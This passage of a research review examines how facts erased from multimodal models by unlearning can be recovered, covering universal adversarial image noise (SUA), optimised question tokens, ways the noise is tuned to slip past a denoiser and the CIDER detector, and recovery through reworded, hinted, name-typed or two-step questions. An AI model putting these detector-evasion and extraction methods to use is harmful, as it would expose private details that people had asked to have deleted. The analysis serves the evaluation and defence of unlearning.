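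SUA also failed to recover about two thirds of the lost fill-in-the-blank accuracy. We can't tell from a failed attack whether unlearning removed those facts or the model still has them and the noise pattern didn't bring them out.

### Adding words to the noise

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the text by adding ten tokens to the question and optimising them with greedy coordinate gradient, which uses gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens. On MLLMU-Bench, this text-only attack raised the accuracy of a model unlearned with gradient difference from 3.67 to 7.17 per cent. Optimising the tokens and the noise together raised it to 21.33 per cent (128 correct answers), compared with 20.67 per cent (124) for the noise alone.

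The researchers infer that pictures are more informative and influential than text in a multimodal model. A simpler explanation is that the two searches differ in size. An attacker can adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers in a picture in small steps, but can only choose ten tokens from a fixed vocabulary when changing the text. The result shows that the picture is easier to optimise, but not necessarily that the facts are stored on the visual side.

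The text-only attack also helps check the main result. Its ten tokens are too few to encode hundreds of answers, yet they raised the number of correct answers from 22 to 43.

### Could the noise contain the answers?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses the facts instead of removing them from the model. This follows only if the answers come from the model and not from the noise.

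The noise is large enough to store the answers itself. In a picture of 336 by 336 pixels, each of the 338,688 values could take 25 whole steps from −12 to +12, which gives about 1.6 million bits, or nearly 200 kilobytes. If the model could read them out, 600 short answers would fill only a small fraction of that space. The result would therefore have meant little if the researchers had tested the pattern only on the samples they used to find it, because the answers could have come from the noise.

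The test on other samples is the strongest part of the argument. The noise pattern is the same for every portrait, and the search for it never used the answers to the test questions, so the noise can't have stored those answers, such as the employer of a person in a portrait.

The noise could push the model towards answers that are common in the benchmark. GPT-4o wrote the profiles and may have given many people the same job, hobby or university. Noise that made "painting" a more likely answer for everyone would then produce some correct answers about people whose hobby the model no longer knew. But it should also produce wrong answers about people in the retain set with other hobbies, and accuracy on that set did not fall. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each answer occurs, so a small effect remains possible.

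The same people may also appear in both halves of the forget set. The researchers say they split the set into 600 training and 600 test samples, but not whether they kept all the questions about one person in the same half. Liu and colleagues wrote more than 14 question-and-answer pairs for each profile in the benchmark. If the researchers split the questions at random, the chance that 14 questions about a given person all fell in the same half is about 1 in 8,000. Almost everyone would then be in both halves, and the "unseen" samples would be new questions about people whose other details had been used in the search.

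This matters because the details of a profile are related. Someone who lives in Oslo is more likely than average to have studied in Norway. If the search had used Lena Forsberg's city, the noise combined with her face might have made Norwegian answers more likely, which could help with a question about her university. The attack would still have revealed something it was not given directly, but this would be weaker evidence that the model had kept the fact.

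The experiments with smaller training sets largely answer this objection. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 samples and report that even 1, 5 or 10 gave "very effective universal perturbations". A search with a single sample can draw on facts about only one person, who is the subject of few of the 600 test questions, so a large rise in accuracy would have to come mostly from questions about other people. A single sample also provides very little information about which answers are common in the benchmark. The researchers present these results in a chart without exact figures, so it is unclear how close the searches with the fewest samples came to 20.67 per cent.

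### A general instruction to answer

If noise trained to make the model give one correct answer about one person also works for other people, its effect must be quite general. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may act as a soft prompt, a set of optimised numbers that works like an instruction but contains no words. The language model receives the picture and the question as one sequence, so making the same change to every picture could work much like putting the same phrase, such as "answer precisely", before every question.

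They base this suggestion on the retain set, where SUA raised the unlearned model's fill-in-the-blank accuracy from 26.33 to 28.67 per cent. Random noise lowered it to 20.08, and text drawn into the image lowered it to 21.67. If SUA's noise only unlocked forgotten facts, it is not obvious why it would help with facts that the model was supposed to keep. The ROUGE-L result for NPO also fits, since an instruction to answer properly would restore the usual phrasing more reliably than the details.

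But on the retain set, the attack produced only 28 more correct answers out of 1,200, and factuality rose only from 2.56 to 2.58. On the forget set, the same attack raised accuracy by 17.00 points. One could reply that a general instruction has more to repair on the forget set, because the unlearned model often fails to produce an answer there at all. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the unlearned model responded to a question about a woman's hobby with a row of dashes. With the noise, it correctly said that she was skilled in painting techniques.

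Accuracy on the retain set also had room to improve. Zhang and colleagues don't give the original model's accuracy on this set. If it was about 56 per cent, as on the forget set, unlearning had lowered accuracy by about 30 points on the people the model was meant to remember, and SUA restored about 8 per cent of that loss. The recovery rate on the forget set was four times as high, so a general instruction probably explains some of the effect but not most of it.

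An instruction to answer precisely doesn't contain the name of a university. If the model responds with the correct one, either its weights still link the face to the university or it made a lucky guess. So a general instruction that brings back correct answers is compatible with suppression, and might even be a clear case of it.

Lucky guesses are the more serious alternative explanation. If the attack only makes an unlearned model answer normally instead of outputting dashes, some of its answers will be right by chance. The portrait also offers clues, since clothing can suggest a job and appearance can make some countries more likely. Guessing would explain the whole result only if the model could fill about one blank in five exactly right without knowing anything about the person. That seems implausible for home addresses but less so for jobs or hobbies, and Zhang and colleagues don't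 break the results down by type of fact. They also didn't run the attack on a retain-only model, which would have shown how often such guesses succeed.

Their existing data might narrow this down. The original model answered 336 of the 600 test questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 124 correctly with the noise. If nearly all of those 124 are among the 336, the noise is probably recovering what the original model knew. If many are not, the model is guessing. The published totals don't show the overlap. Chen and colleagues ask for a related comparison in their version of the test, between each answer under attack and the unlearned model's answer to the same question without the attack. They also ask for results on the retain set.

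The noise might also work by disrupting the suppression. An unlearned MLLM may detect forgotten faces, as the text-only models in Ren and colleagues' survey seemed to detect forgotten authors. If so, the noise could prevent that detection while the rest of the model could still identify the person. This would explain why the effect is large on the forget set and small on the retain set, and why a single training sample may be enough to find a pattern that works for other people. This remains a hypothesis because Zhang and colleagues measured answers and did not examine how the noise changes the model's internal processing.

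### Edinburgh or MIT

In another example, Zhang and colleagues showed the unlearned model a portrait of a man and asked which academic institution he had attended. The correct answer was the University of Edinburgh, but the model answered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When they added the noise to the same portrait, the model answered Edinburgh.

The idea that the noise acts as a general instruction to answer explains this example less well than the one with the dashes. Without the noise, the model already answered in a complete and sensible sentence, so the noise changed the content of the answer and not just its form. The model also wrote "was educated at" where the reference had "attended", so it was not simply repeating a stored string.

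An example with invented logits shows how a small change can have this effect. Each institution is treated as a single token, and the unlearned model gives Edinburgh a logit of 4 and MIT a logit of 5. The model picks the higher one, so it names MIT. If these were the only two candidates, Edinburgh would have a probability of 27 per cent. If the noise then raises Edinburgh's logit to 6 and leaves MIT's at 5, Edinburgh's probability rises to 73 per cent and the model names it. The answer changes from completely wrong to completely right, although Edinburgh's logit rose by only 2.

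The correct answer was probably much further behind than this in most of the real cases. With a probability of 27 per cent, Edinburgh would appear at least once in six random samples about 85 per cent of the time. Yet sampling six answers and counting the best gave only 25 correct answers out of 600, three more than the unlearned model got without any attack. The sampling method considers only the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, so with two candidates it would never pick one whose score trailed by more than about 2.2. The noise therefore seems to do more than change the order of answers with nearly equal scores.

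The example doesn't show whether the noise raised Edinburgh's score because of the man's face or would raise it for any face. One test would be to add the same noise to portraits of people who studied elsewhere and check whether the model answers "Edinburgh" for them too. The retain-set results make a strong effect that doesn't depend on the face unlikely across the whole benchmark, but they can't rule it out for a single answer. The researchers also chose the example themselves, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

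### What the experiments leave open

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Idefics2 from 2024, and both are small by current standards. A larger model might store a fact in more places, which could make the fact harder to unlearn and easier to recover. A larger model might also react less to small changes in the picture. The experiments don't show which of these possibilities is right.

Zhang and colleagues also tested only two unlearning methods, and neither was built for MLLMs, as *MMUnlearner* and the neuron pruning of MANU were. The similar recovery rates for the two methods suggest that the result does not depend on the exact form of the loss, but they provide little evidence about methods that edit selected parts of the model.

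The people are all invented. The noise might bring back facts about real people more easily, because the model may have learned those facts better. But it might also transfer less well from one person to another, because real people's data doesn't come in profiles with the same fields and style of answer.

Zhang and colleagues have no black-box version of the search, since even the grey-box one needs output scores. But using a finished pattern only requires adding the noise to a picture. If a provider hosts an unlearned model whose weights are also public, one person could use the weights to find the pattern and share it with anyone who can upload a photo. The pattern should also work on the hosted copy, provided the service doesn't alter the pixels much before passing them to the model.

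## How the noise is kept from being detected or filtered out

The word "stealthy" in SUA's name means that a person looking at the altered portrait should notice nothing, and that a program checking pictures before they reach the model should find nothing unusual. To keep people from noticing the noise, Zhang and colleagues rely on limiting the change in each colour value to 12 steps out of 255. They show example pictures but report no test with human viewers.

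The second property concerns embeddings, which noise too faint to see can still change a great deal. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) compared clean and attacked pictures inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that the difference grew from layer to layer of the vision encoder and persisted in the language model. A filter that compares embeddings might therefore catch noise that a person would miss. A filter can also miss what a person would see. FigStep's text is in plain view, yet the two filters that Zhang and colleagues tested removed only two or three of its 35 correct answers.

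The filter is probably a bigger obstacle to this attack than human inspection, because a hosted service would normally process the attacker's uploaded portrait without anyone looking at it.

### A denoiser and a detector

The simpler of the two defences cleans every picture before the model receives it, using DnCNN, a neural network that estimates the noise in a picture so that it can be subtracted. *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2016) introduced DnCNN to remove random noise of unknown strength. SUA's search chooses each noise value for its effect on the model, so the noise is not random, and DnCNN's training doesn't ensure that it will remove the parts that affect the model.

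The other defence is a detector called CIDER. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, designed it to catch pictures optimised to make a model comply with a harmful request. They found that the embedding of such a picture is closer to the embedding of the request than that of a clean picture is, and that denoising reverses part of this. CIDER therefore calculates

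drop = similarity(question, uploaded picture) − similarity(question, denoised picture)

and refuses to answer if the drop exceeds a threshold. The similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CIDER cleans the picture with a diffusion model in up to 350 small steps and repeats the comparison every 50 steps. With a threshold that let 95 per cent of clean pictures through, it caught about 80 per cent of the attacked ones.

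SUA may be harder for such a detector to catch. "Where does she live?" is an ordinary question, and the attacker adds the same noise whatever the question is, so the noise is unlikely to move a portrait closer to any particular question. Zhang and colleagues also adapted CIDER for their experiments. They name only one denoiser, DnCNN, and don't give the threshold, so their results may not apply to the detector as Xu and colleagues published it.

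### The two extra terms

SUA's main objective rewards noise that makes the correct answer more likely. The denoising term applies the same loss to the cleaned picture:

denoising loss = sum over the attacker's examples of −log P(answer | D(image + δ), question)

D is the denoiser and δ is the noise pattern. Because the denoiser, DnCNN, is a neural network, the search can use gradients computed through it to find changes that still work after denoising.

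The alignment term measures the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy portrait and its denoised version. A white-box attacker takes both embeddings from the model's projector. A grey-box attacker can't access these, so they use embeddings from CLIP, a public model whose image encoder is part of many MLLMs.

The published formula for this term seems to have the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues write that the term maximises the similarity, but both the preprint and the conference version add it to a total that the search minimises, which would push the two embeddings apart. The version that makes sense is

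total loss = answer loss + denoising loss − α × similarity

where α sets the weight of the alignment term. Their measurements support the minus sign, because similarity rose and detection fell as they increased α. They used 0.7, above which the benefit was marginal.

It may seem odd to compare two pictures in order to evade a detector that compares pictures with text. But if two embeddings are almost the same, their similarity to any third embedding is almost the same too. For embeddings scaled to length 1,

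largest possible drop = √(2 × (1 − similarity of the two pictures))

If the similarity is 0.98, the drop can't exceed 0.2, and at 0.995 it can't exceed 0.1. This holds for every question, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the detector will use. But the detector's denoiser and embeddings have to be the same as the attacker's, or very similar.

### Results with the defences in place

Zhang and colleagues tested both defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, unlearned with gradient difference. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, in per cent, was as follows:

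| Attack | No defence | Detector | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Random noise | 4.33 | 3.33 | 3.83 |
| Best of six sampled answers | 4.17 | 4.00 | 4.13 |
| Best of six rewordings | 4.67 | 4.17 | 4.67 |
| Text drawn into the image | 5.83 | 5.50 | 5.33 |
| SUA, grey-box | 7.83 | 7.33 | 7.16 |
| SUA, white-box | 20.67 | 17.67 | 19.83 |

Under white-box SUA, the model got 119 of the 600 answers right with the denoiser on, compared with 124 without it. The denoiser also lowered the model's score by four when there was no attack, so the drop of five suggests it did almost nothing against the noise in particular. In the Edinburgh example, the model still named the right university after the denoiser had cleaned the portrait.

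It isn't clear that the denoising term is why the noise gets through DnCNN. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version of SUA without the term, and the noise might have gotten through anyway.

In a separate test of the alignment term, leaving it out made the attack slightly more accurate when there was no defence, but much less accurate when the detector was on. The sizes of these changes appear only in a chart. The detector could evidently catch noise from an attacker who hadn't prepared for it.

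The detector reduced the number of correct answers from 124 to 106 against the full version of SUA. If it was equally likely to flag a portrait whether or not the model would have answered correctly, it flagged only about 15 per cent of the portraits.

Detection also depends on the strength of the noise. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on how much each colour value could change, the detector caught more portraits, with or without the alignment term, although the term lowered detection at every strength. Their chart goes up to about 80 steps, almost a third of the colour range, where a person would probably see the noise as well. They don't report accuracy at these other strengths. An attacker could presumably use fainter noise to avoid detection, but we can't tell how many answers the attack would lose.

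### The cost of false alarms

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that refuses every picture would stop SUA completely. Zhang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and don't report results on the retain set with either defence on.

The paper's table gives a rough clue to the detector's threshold. Three of its rows involve clean portraits (no attack, rewording the question, and sampling several answers). These produced 22, 28 and 25 correct answers without the detector, and 22, 25 and 24 with it. The loss of 4 out of 75, or about 5 per cent, would fit a threshold that lets 95 per cent of clean pictures through. However, the numbers are very small, and sampled answers vary between runs anyway.

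Wrongly flagging even 5 per cent of clean pictures is a lot for a busy service. Suppose 100 of a million uploaded pictures carry an attack and the detector catches 80 of them. It would also refuse about 50,000 harmless pictures, so only about one refusal in 600 would be correct.

Xu and colleagues found that CIDER lowered performance on a benchmark of ordinary picture questions by roughly 30 per cent, which they attribute to its refusing to answer whenever it flags a picture. When they gave the model the denoised picture instead of refusing, ordinary performance hardly changed, but the defence became much weaker. *VALD* (2026), a later detector that checks pictures in two stages to save computation, has a related problem, because the more pictures it passes as clean, the greater the risk of missing an attacked one.

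### Filters the attacker doesn't know

In the SUA experiments, the attacker prepares the noise against the denoiser the defender uses. A real service could keep its preprocessing secret or change it at random for each upload. Zhang and colleagues tested neither, but later work on ordinary MLLMs suggests that both could help the defender.

SmoothShift is a randomised defence that smooths the picture slightly with a randomly chosen method, then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount. The idea came from an observation about the vision encoder's patches, which are 14 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5. When Chen, Ouyang and Wu shifted one attacked picture by 3 pixels, the model answered correctly again, but a shift of 14 pixels didn't help. Across a larger set of pictures, shifts of one or two whole patches also helped much less than other shifts. The noise apparently depends on where each pixel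 falls within its patch, which shifting the picture by a whole patch doesn't change.

Without the defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 48.61 per cent on questions about text in clean pictures, and 4.06 per cent when noise could change each colour value by up to 16 steps, somewhat more than SUA allows. SmoothShift raised the score on noisy pictures to 34.32 per cent and lowered the score on clean pictures only slightly, to 45.78 per cent.

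*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports similar results. Randomly transforming the input image raised the performance of ordinary MLLMs under attack from near zero to about the level of models built to resist such noise. The attacker knew the model's weights but not how the image was transformed before the model processed it.

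These results may not carry over to SUA. The attacks on SmoothShift used separate noise for each picture and tried to make the model answer wrongly, while SUA uses one pattern for all portraits and tries to make the model answer correctly. A pattern that works on hundreds of portraits may depend less on fine detail. But its position relative to the image patches has always been the same, so even a 3-pixel shift could disrupt it.

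An attacker can also prepare for random transformations by minimising the average loss over many random versions of the filter. SUA's denoising term minimises the loss for only a single fixed filter. When Chen, Ouyang and Wu tried the averaging attack on SmoothShift, accuracy generally fell further as the attacker averaged over more versions, but it stayed higher than without a defence.

Random preprocessing should cause particular trouble for grey-box SUA, which estimates each slope from the difference between two measured losses. If the true difference is 0.02 and the preprocessing shifts each measurement by about 0.1, the attacker would have to repeat the pair of measurements about 200 times to reduce the error to 0.01. Estimating the slope in one direction would therefore take about 400 queries.

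*CoDefend* (2025) trains a diffusion model as the denoiser, using pairs of attacked and original pictures. Unlike DnCNN, it therefore learns to remove adversarial noise specifically. Malik and colleagues found that MLLMs were much harder to mislead when built on vision encoders already trained on attacked pictures, but that applying adversarial training directly to a standard MLLM made it worse on both clean and attacked pictures.

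No one appears to have published a test of any of these defences on an unlearned model. In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen and colleagues ran SUA on models unlearned with ten methods, but they combined its result with those of four other input tests in a single score and didn't report how the attack does against an image filter. A useful experiment would test SmoothShift or a similar defence on an unlearned model, first against the existing noise pattern and then against one optimised to get past the defence, and report accuracy on the retain set each time.

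### What a working filter would protect

If a service had a filter that stopped SUA every time and never refused a clean picture, users who could only upload pictures through that service could no longer use the noise to recover Lena Forsberg's address. The filter would also stop someone who had prepared the noise on another copy of the model. *LAMP* (2026) uses public models to find universal perturbations for attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect, though not to recover unlearned facts.

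If the developer also released the weights, anyone who downloaded them could leave out the filter, just as they could leave out MLLMEraser's steering. They could also skip the noise and alter the weights until the answers return, as *POPS* (2026) does. A vision encoder trained to resist noise is harder to leave out because it is part of the released model, but it only makes the noise less effective and doesn't remove any facts.

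The filter also wouldn't make the unlearning genuine, because it doesn't change the model's weights. If the weights link her face to Oslo, they still do with the filter on. The filter only stops users of the service from retrieving that link with a doctored photo.

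## Recovery through other questions, context and text in images

An image filter cannot detect an attack in which someone uploads an unaltered portrait and asks a new question, or types "Lena Forsberg" without uploading a portrait. Either approach needs only black-box access and no technical skill. Unlearning trains a model on a limited set of prompts, and other prompts may still elicit the same fact.

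### Naming a face and confirming a name

Lin and colleagues compared thirteen unlearning methods on a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They chose ten celebrities from VGGFace2, a collection of face photos, each of whom the model recognised in more than 400 photos. Each method had to make the model forget the names of three of them (the football manager Alex Ferguson and the politicians Chris Christie and George Osborne) and still recognise the other seven. The model had learned these faces in its original training, so the doubts about invented profiles don't apply here.

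The researchers tested each model on 100 photos per person and calculated

forgetting score = 100 − accuracy on the forget set

For naming questions, an answer counts as accurate if it contains the person's name or an alias. The original model named the three people in 77.33 per cent of their photos, so its forgetting score was 22.67. Even a model that outputs gibberish would score 100. After gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and two other methods, the model named fewer than 5 per cent of the people it was supposed to keep, so these five methods' high forgetting scores are almost no evidence of deletion.

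The table gives results for five of the other eight methods. The accuracy on the people to keep is in brackets.

| Method | Asked for the name | Reworded request | Yes/no question | Asked with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.67 (81.14) | 17.00 (81.14) | 2.00 (99.14) | 10.33 (95.00) |
| RMU | 54.00 (40.57) | 98.00 (4.14) | 23.33 (94.29) | 20.67 (79.86) |
| WGA | 39.67 (93.43) | 46.00 (81.29) | 76.67 (97.71) | 36.00 (98.29) |
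| SLUG | 95.67 (21.29) | 74.67 (49.00) | 11.33 (95.00) | 67.33 (57.86) |
| MMUnlearner | 100.00 (86.86) | 100.00 (91.43) | 59.00 (99.29) | 100.00 (96.71) |
| HFRU | 99.67 (99.14) | 99.67 (99.57) | 96.00 (99.43) | 99.67 (99.86) |

RMU pushes the model's internal representation of forget-set inputs in a random direction. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to words to which the model still assigns high probability. SLUG changes a single layer in one step.

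Rewording the request as "Please identify the person in the image" had no consistent effect. It brought back some names after SLUG, but after RMU it almost stopped the model from naming anyone, including people it was not meant to forget.

When asked who is in a photo of Alex Ferguson, the model has to output his name. The question "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" supplies the name, so the model only has to compare it with the face and output "yes". Training that makes the name a less likely output may leave this comparison intact. After MMUnlearner, the model never named any of the three people, but it answered "yes" for 123 of 300 photos of them (41 per cent). HFRU did much better, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its changes to the vision encoder, which leave the model less information about the face to compare with the name.

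However, the correct answer in this test was always yes, so a model that agreed with every question would get a forgetting score of 0 and full marks on the people to keep without recognising anyone. Some damaged models may have come close to this. After SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the model could name almost nobody, yet it said yes for 85 per cent of the photos of people it should have forgotten and 47 per cent of those it should have kept. Recognition seems unlikely to produce that pattern. MMUnlearner's model did treat the two groups differently, saying yes for 41 per cent of the forgotten people and 99 per cent of the others, but we can't tell how many of the 123 were real recognitions. Asking whether a photo of Ferguson shows Osborne would have helped separate recognition from agreement.

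The results for WGA show the opposite pattern. The model named the forgotten people in 60 per cent of their photos but confirmed their names in only 23 per cent. A low score on either kind of question therefore does not guarantee a low score on the other.

### Hints about the person

For the last column of the table, the researchers put a short description before the question. Ferguson's was "He is a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams." They left out names and kept the descriptions too vague to identify anyone with certainty.

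With these hints, SLUG's forgetting score fell from 95.67 to 67.33 and RMU's from 54.00 to 20.67, while the scores of HFRU and MMUnlearner did not change. Lin and colleagues explain the falls by two weak signals that together are enough to produce the right name. Unlearning weakened the link from the face to the name but did not remove it, and the hint makes some names more likely within the language model.

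Part of the effect arises because the context makes the task easier, as it would for a person told that a face belongs to a football coach. The context also lowered the original model's score, from 22.67 to 10.33. The original model's accuracy on the forget set rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 28 for SLUG and 33 for RMU, but it had less room to improve because it already named most of the photos correctly.

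The people the models were meant to remember provide a better comparison. Hints raised accuracy on them by 37 percentage points for SLUG and 39 for RMU, more than on the forgotten people. So in both cases the hints mostly repaired general damage to the model's ability to name faces. Even without hints, RMU hardly separated the two groups. Its model named the person in 46 per cent of the photos of forgotten people and 41 per cent of the others, and with hints these figures rose to 79 and 80 per cent. SLUG did retain some specific forgetting, since with hints its model named the person in 33 per cent of the photos of forgotten people and 58 per cent of the others.

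A hint might also let the model guess a name without using the face. Lin and colleagues report no test with the hint alone or with someone else's photo. The HFRU results are some evidence against pure guessing. HFRU leaves the language model's weights unchanged, yet even with hints the model named the person in only one of the 300 photos. This isn't conclusive, because HFRU's altered vision encoder might steer the language model towards a different description of the person.

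HFRU's results are impressive, but the same five researchers developed the method and ran the comparison. They tested only three people, and only whether the model could name them from their faces. They didn't type "Alex Ferguson" and ask about him. When they trained HFRU's model further on photos from the forget set, it gave the names again.

### New pictures and new questions

*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) varied the picture as well as the question. Its benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 picture questions that require outside knowledge, about general rather than private facts. The researchers deleted these facts from LLaVA-1.5-7B with a small LoRA edit to one layer of the language model, then tried to recover them.

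The picture attack used an image generator to draw a new picture from a written description of the original, so that the same answer still applied. The question attack added a prompt before the question telling the model that it was an AI with access to vast knowledge. The combination of the two was meant to be the strongest attack. Milder changes, such as speckled noise or an irrelevant opening sentence, usually recovered less.

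An attack counts as successful if the correct answer is among 20 candidates. Patil and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to try several answers, and that a person checking whether a company has deleted their data already knows which one is right. This criterion is reasonable for a street address, where a list of 20 would be a serious leak, but generous for a question with only a few plausible answers. The researchers didn't run the attacks on a model that had never learned the facts, so it is unclear how many successes were guesses, and the rates are not comparable with SUA's recovery rates.

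They tested six ways of deleting a fact, which they call defences. Success rates in per cent were as follows:

| Defence | New picture | New question | Both | Reading hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to give an empty answer | 68.2 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 77.7 |
| Train it to give a false answer | 36.6 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 42.3 |
| Lower the probability of the answer | 32.0 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 30.0 |
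| Make intermediate layers uncertain | 30.4 | 40.2 | 43.1 | 18.5 |
| Lower the probability, with reworded questions in training | 20.3 | 23.7 | 32.2 | 15.9 |
| Keep the answer out of intermediate layers | 5.8 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 3.6 |

Training the model to give an empty answer such as "I don't know" was by far the weakest defence. It does little to lower the correct answer's rank among the model's possible answers, and an attacker who can collect 20 candidates only needs the correct one to rank near the top.

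The last column reports a white-box attack. The attacker takes the hidden state at each layer, converts it into token probabilities with the model's own output step, and collects the most likely tokens. The answer may appear among them even if later layers suppress it. The best defence trains directly against this attack by pushing the answer out of the top candidates at selected layers. Its 3.6 per cent therefore mostly shows whether training met its own target, and the 15.7 per cent for the combined attack is a better guide to the defence's general strength.

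Patil and colleagues conclude that attacking through both image and text works better than attacking through only one. Most rows support this, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, which weakens the evidence. For the defence that lowers the answer's probability, one table gives the question attack a success rate of 39.0 per cent and another gives 46.3. At the higher rate, the question alone would do slightly better than the combination. The figures for the other defences also differ between the two tables, most of all for the empty answer, where the question attack succeeds in 79.3 per cent of cases in one and 34.3 in the other. The results for new pictures don't have this problem, and they show that deleting a fact for one picture often leaves it recoverable through another.

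An edit in one layer responds to the hidden states that the original picture and question produce. A new picture with the same content produces somewhat different hidden states, so it may not trigger the edit even though the rest of the model still recognises the subject. Adding reworded questions to the training data helped against every kind of rewording tested, but adding altered pictures helped only against pictures altered in the same way.

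When Patil and colleagues applied their best defence to the projector instead of the language model, the combined attack succeeded in 57.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.7 per cent when they applied it to the language model. They suggest that the language model holds most of the information. If so, editing the projector only blocks access to it through certain pictures. In a separate comparison, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 resisted attacks better than the 7-billion one. This gives a little support to the idea that unlearning is easier to do safely in larger models, though two sizes of one old model can't establish a trend.

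Prompts that urge the model to answer are much less effective against some later unlearning methods. In *CUSE*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that such a prompt raised forget-set accuracy on a multiple-choice test only from 11.20 to 12.80 per cent.

### Typing the name instead of showing the face

The easiest way to recover an unlearned fact may be to switch between picture and text. A provider that receives a deletion request with a portrait might unlearn only the answers to questions about that portrait. A user who knows the person's name could then ask about them in text, and someone with only a photo could first look for the name elsewhere.

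In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on 500 public figures whom models already knew. They applied unlearning methods to Qwen3-VL-8B to make it forget everything about 30 per cent of them. Gradient difference lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 60.44 to 13.98 per cent when the question came with a photo. When the same question used the person's name, accuracy rose slightly, from 59.97 to 62.28 per cent. MMUnlearner, which is meant to remove only visual knowledge, gave nearly identical results. On Gemma3-12B, gradient difference again greatly lowered accuracy for photos but did not lower it for names.

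The model clearly still contained the facts. Guang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly suppressed recognition of the face. Training a model to forget everything about a person encourages this shortcut, because failing to recognise the face is enough to get all the picture questions wrong.

Their second experiment discouraged the shortcut by requiring the model to forget only sensitive facts about each person and keep the others, so it still needed to recognise the face. Gradient difference then lowered accuracy on the sensitive facts from 65.31 to 34.80 per cent with photos and from 60.20 to 31.20 per cent with names. Accuracy on the other facts held up, although the model's score on a general test fell from 90.07 to 84.19. At least with this method, a request to delete one fact may therefore lead to deeper unlearning of that fact than a request to delete everything about the person.

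Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, also ran the test in the other direction. They chose 250 real people, places, films and other subjects that the models recognised both by name and by picture, and trained the models to forget facts about them, using either text alone or text with pictures. They used different pictures for training and testing. In Qwen3-VL-8B, text-only NPO lowered accuracy from 85.1 to 49.8 per cent when the question gave the name, but only from 82.6 to 71.0 per cent when it showed a picture. In one example, the unlearned model said it didn't know where Taylor Swift was born when the question named her, but gave the correct town when shown her photo.

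With this method, text-only unlearning probably caused even the smaller drop on picture questions by damaging the model in general, rather than by making it forget these subjects in particular. Accuracy on picture questions about subjects it was meant to keep fell by about as much, from 80.8 to 68.9 per cent.

Text-only unlearning mostly didn't carry over to pictures. It should have if the model first turned a face into a name and then looked up the fact as it does for a typed name. The model may instead reach the fact from a picture by a partly separate path. Or the unlearned model may be reacting to the written name, which a photo doesn't contain. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and in both the fact is still in the weights.

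Unlearning with pictures carried over better. With NPO, accuracy fell from 82.6 to 45.2 per cent on picture questions and from 85.1 to 62.9 per cent on questions by name. About half of the second drop could again be general damage, since accuracy by name on subjects to keep fell from 82.3 to 69.8 per cent. This result looks milder than Guang and colleagues' finding for gradient difference, but their NPO results help explain the difference, since NPO lowered their model's accuracy by name by 6.1 points for the people to forget and 6.2 for the people to keep. Some of what looks like transfer from pictures to text may be the unlearning method making the model worse in general.

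### Questions that go around the fact

Suppose a model has been made to unlearn that Lena Forsberg lives in Oslo, and it no longer answers when asked where she lives. A user could still ask for the currency of the country she lives in. Unless the model has stored a direct link between her and the currency, it has to use the deleted fact to answer, but it doesn't have to output "Oslo".

Liu, Chen and colleagues included 3,398 such two-step questions. After text-only NPO, accuracy on them fell from 69.7 to 53.1 per cent when the question gave the name, a loss of about a quarter, compared with two fifths for direct questions. The model may therefore still use facts internally that it no longer states. But many two-step answers are probably countries or other common categories, which are easier to guess than a birthplace. The researchers don't report how often a model without the facts would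 answer correctly.

Plain rewording also raised the unlearned model's score here, from 49.8 to 55.6 per cent, while the original model's fell slightly, from 85.1 to 82.0. Rewording had a smaller effect in the SUA experiments. The totals don't show whether the reworded questions recovered the same facts that the unlearned model had failed to give when asked directly.

An attacker could also work out who someone is by combining several answers that each look harmless. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not jointly testing whether separate observations remain tied to one person and whether they can be combined to identify that person.

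### Writing the question into the picture

MLLMs can read text in pictures, so a user can put the question in an image instead of typing it. The words then reach the language model as image embeddings, which differ from the embeddings of typed words even if the model interprets both the same way. If unlearning has trained the language model to react to certain typed words, the same words in a picture may not trigger that reaction.

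*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) tested this on models that had unlearned harmful behaviour from text alone. Showing them 90 images containing written harmful requests brought back some of the behaviour, although the paper's proposed method largely prevented this. The result may not apply to private facts, because refusing a harmful request is a different task from forgetting a person's address.

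Drawing text into the image recovered little of the unlearned information in the SUA experiments, but those models had unlearned from portraits paired with questions, so training had already changed how they responded to pictures. Drawn-in text should recover more after text-only unlearning. A direct test would be to unlearn Lena Forsberg's address from typed questions, then compare the model's answers when her name is typed with its answers when her name appears only as writing in a picture.

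## Recovery through further training

Rewording a question or doctoring a photo does not change the model's weights. Someone who has downloaded the weights, or who uses a hosted service that offers fine-tuning, can also train the unlearned model further. If forgotten answers then return, the model has relearned them. Relearning can also happen by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes an unlearned model for its own product.

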